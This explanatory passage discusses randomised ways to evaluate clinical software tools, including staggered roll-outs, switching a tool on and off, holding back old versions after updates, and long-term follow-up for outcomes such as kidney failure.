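A hospital group that plans to install a tool everywhere can stagger the roll-out in random order, as the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts did. This adds little cost, and every site still receives the tool. The weakness is that other things can change during the roll-out, as they did in SCREEN when COVID-19 arrived. Including more sites and keeping the roll-out short reduce this problem.

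Another option is to switch the tool on and off at random, for example by patient or by week. This compares each clinic with itself, so differences between clinics matter less. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes a programme at NYU Langone Health in New York that, in its first year, completed ten randomised tests of the health system's own procedures. Most of these tested simple changes, such as the wording of reminders, which are easier to test than a diagnostic tool.

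Switching the tool on and off can hide a benefit if clinicians learn from it. A nurse who has had good sepsis alerts for a week may notice sepsis sooner the next week without them. Randomly choosing which clinicians get the tool for the whole trial avoids most of this problem, but needs more patients.

Once a product is in use, the company can leave a small random group of users on the previous version after each update. If 5% of a million users keep the old version for three months, the company has a comparison group of 50,000 people at almost no cost. Comparing the two groups would detect an update that makes outcomes worse, which ordinary monitoring could easily miss if the mix of patients or the season changed at the same time. The comparison can't show whether the original version was better than nothing, so someone still has to test that in a trial first.

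Developers also don't need a new outcome trial for every update. They could rerun accuracy tests each time and repeat the trial only when they change something important, such as the underlying model or who receives the alerts. Someone independent should decide in advance which changes count as important, because a company will be tempted to classify changes in whatever way lets it keep a good trial result or dismiss a bad one.

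None of these designs helps much when the outcome takes many years to appear. If a diabetes app prevents kidney failure in 2040, the company can't prove it by 2027, however many users the app has. For now, an insurer has to rely on a surrogate measure for such products, but it could ask the company to randomise access at the start and let researchers follow both groups through medical records for the next ten or fifteen years.
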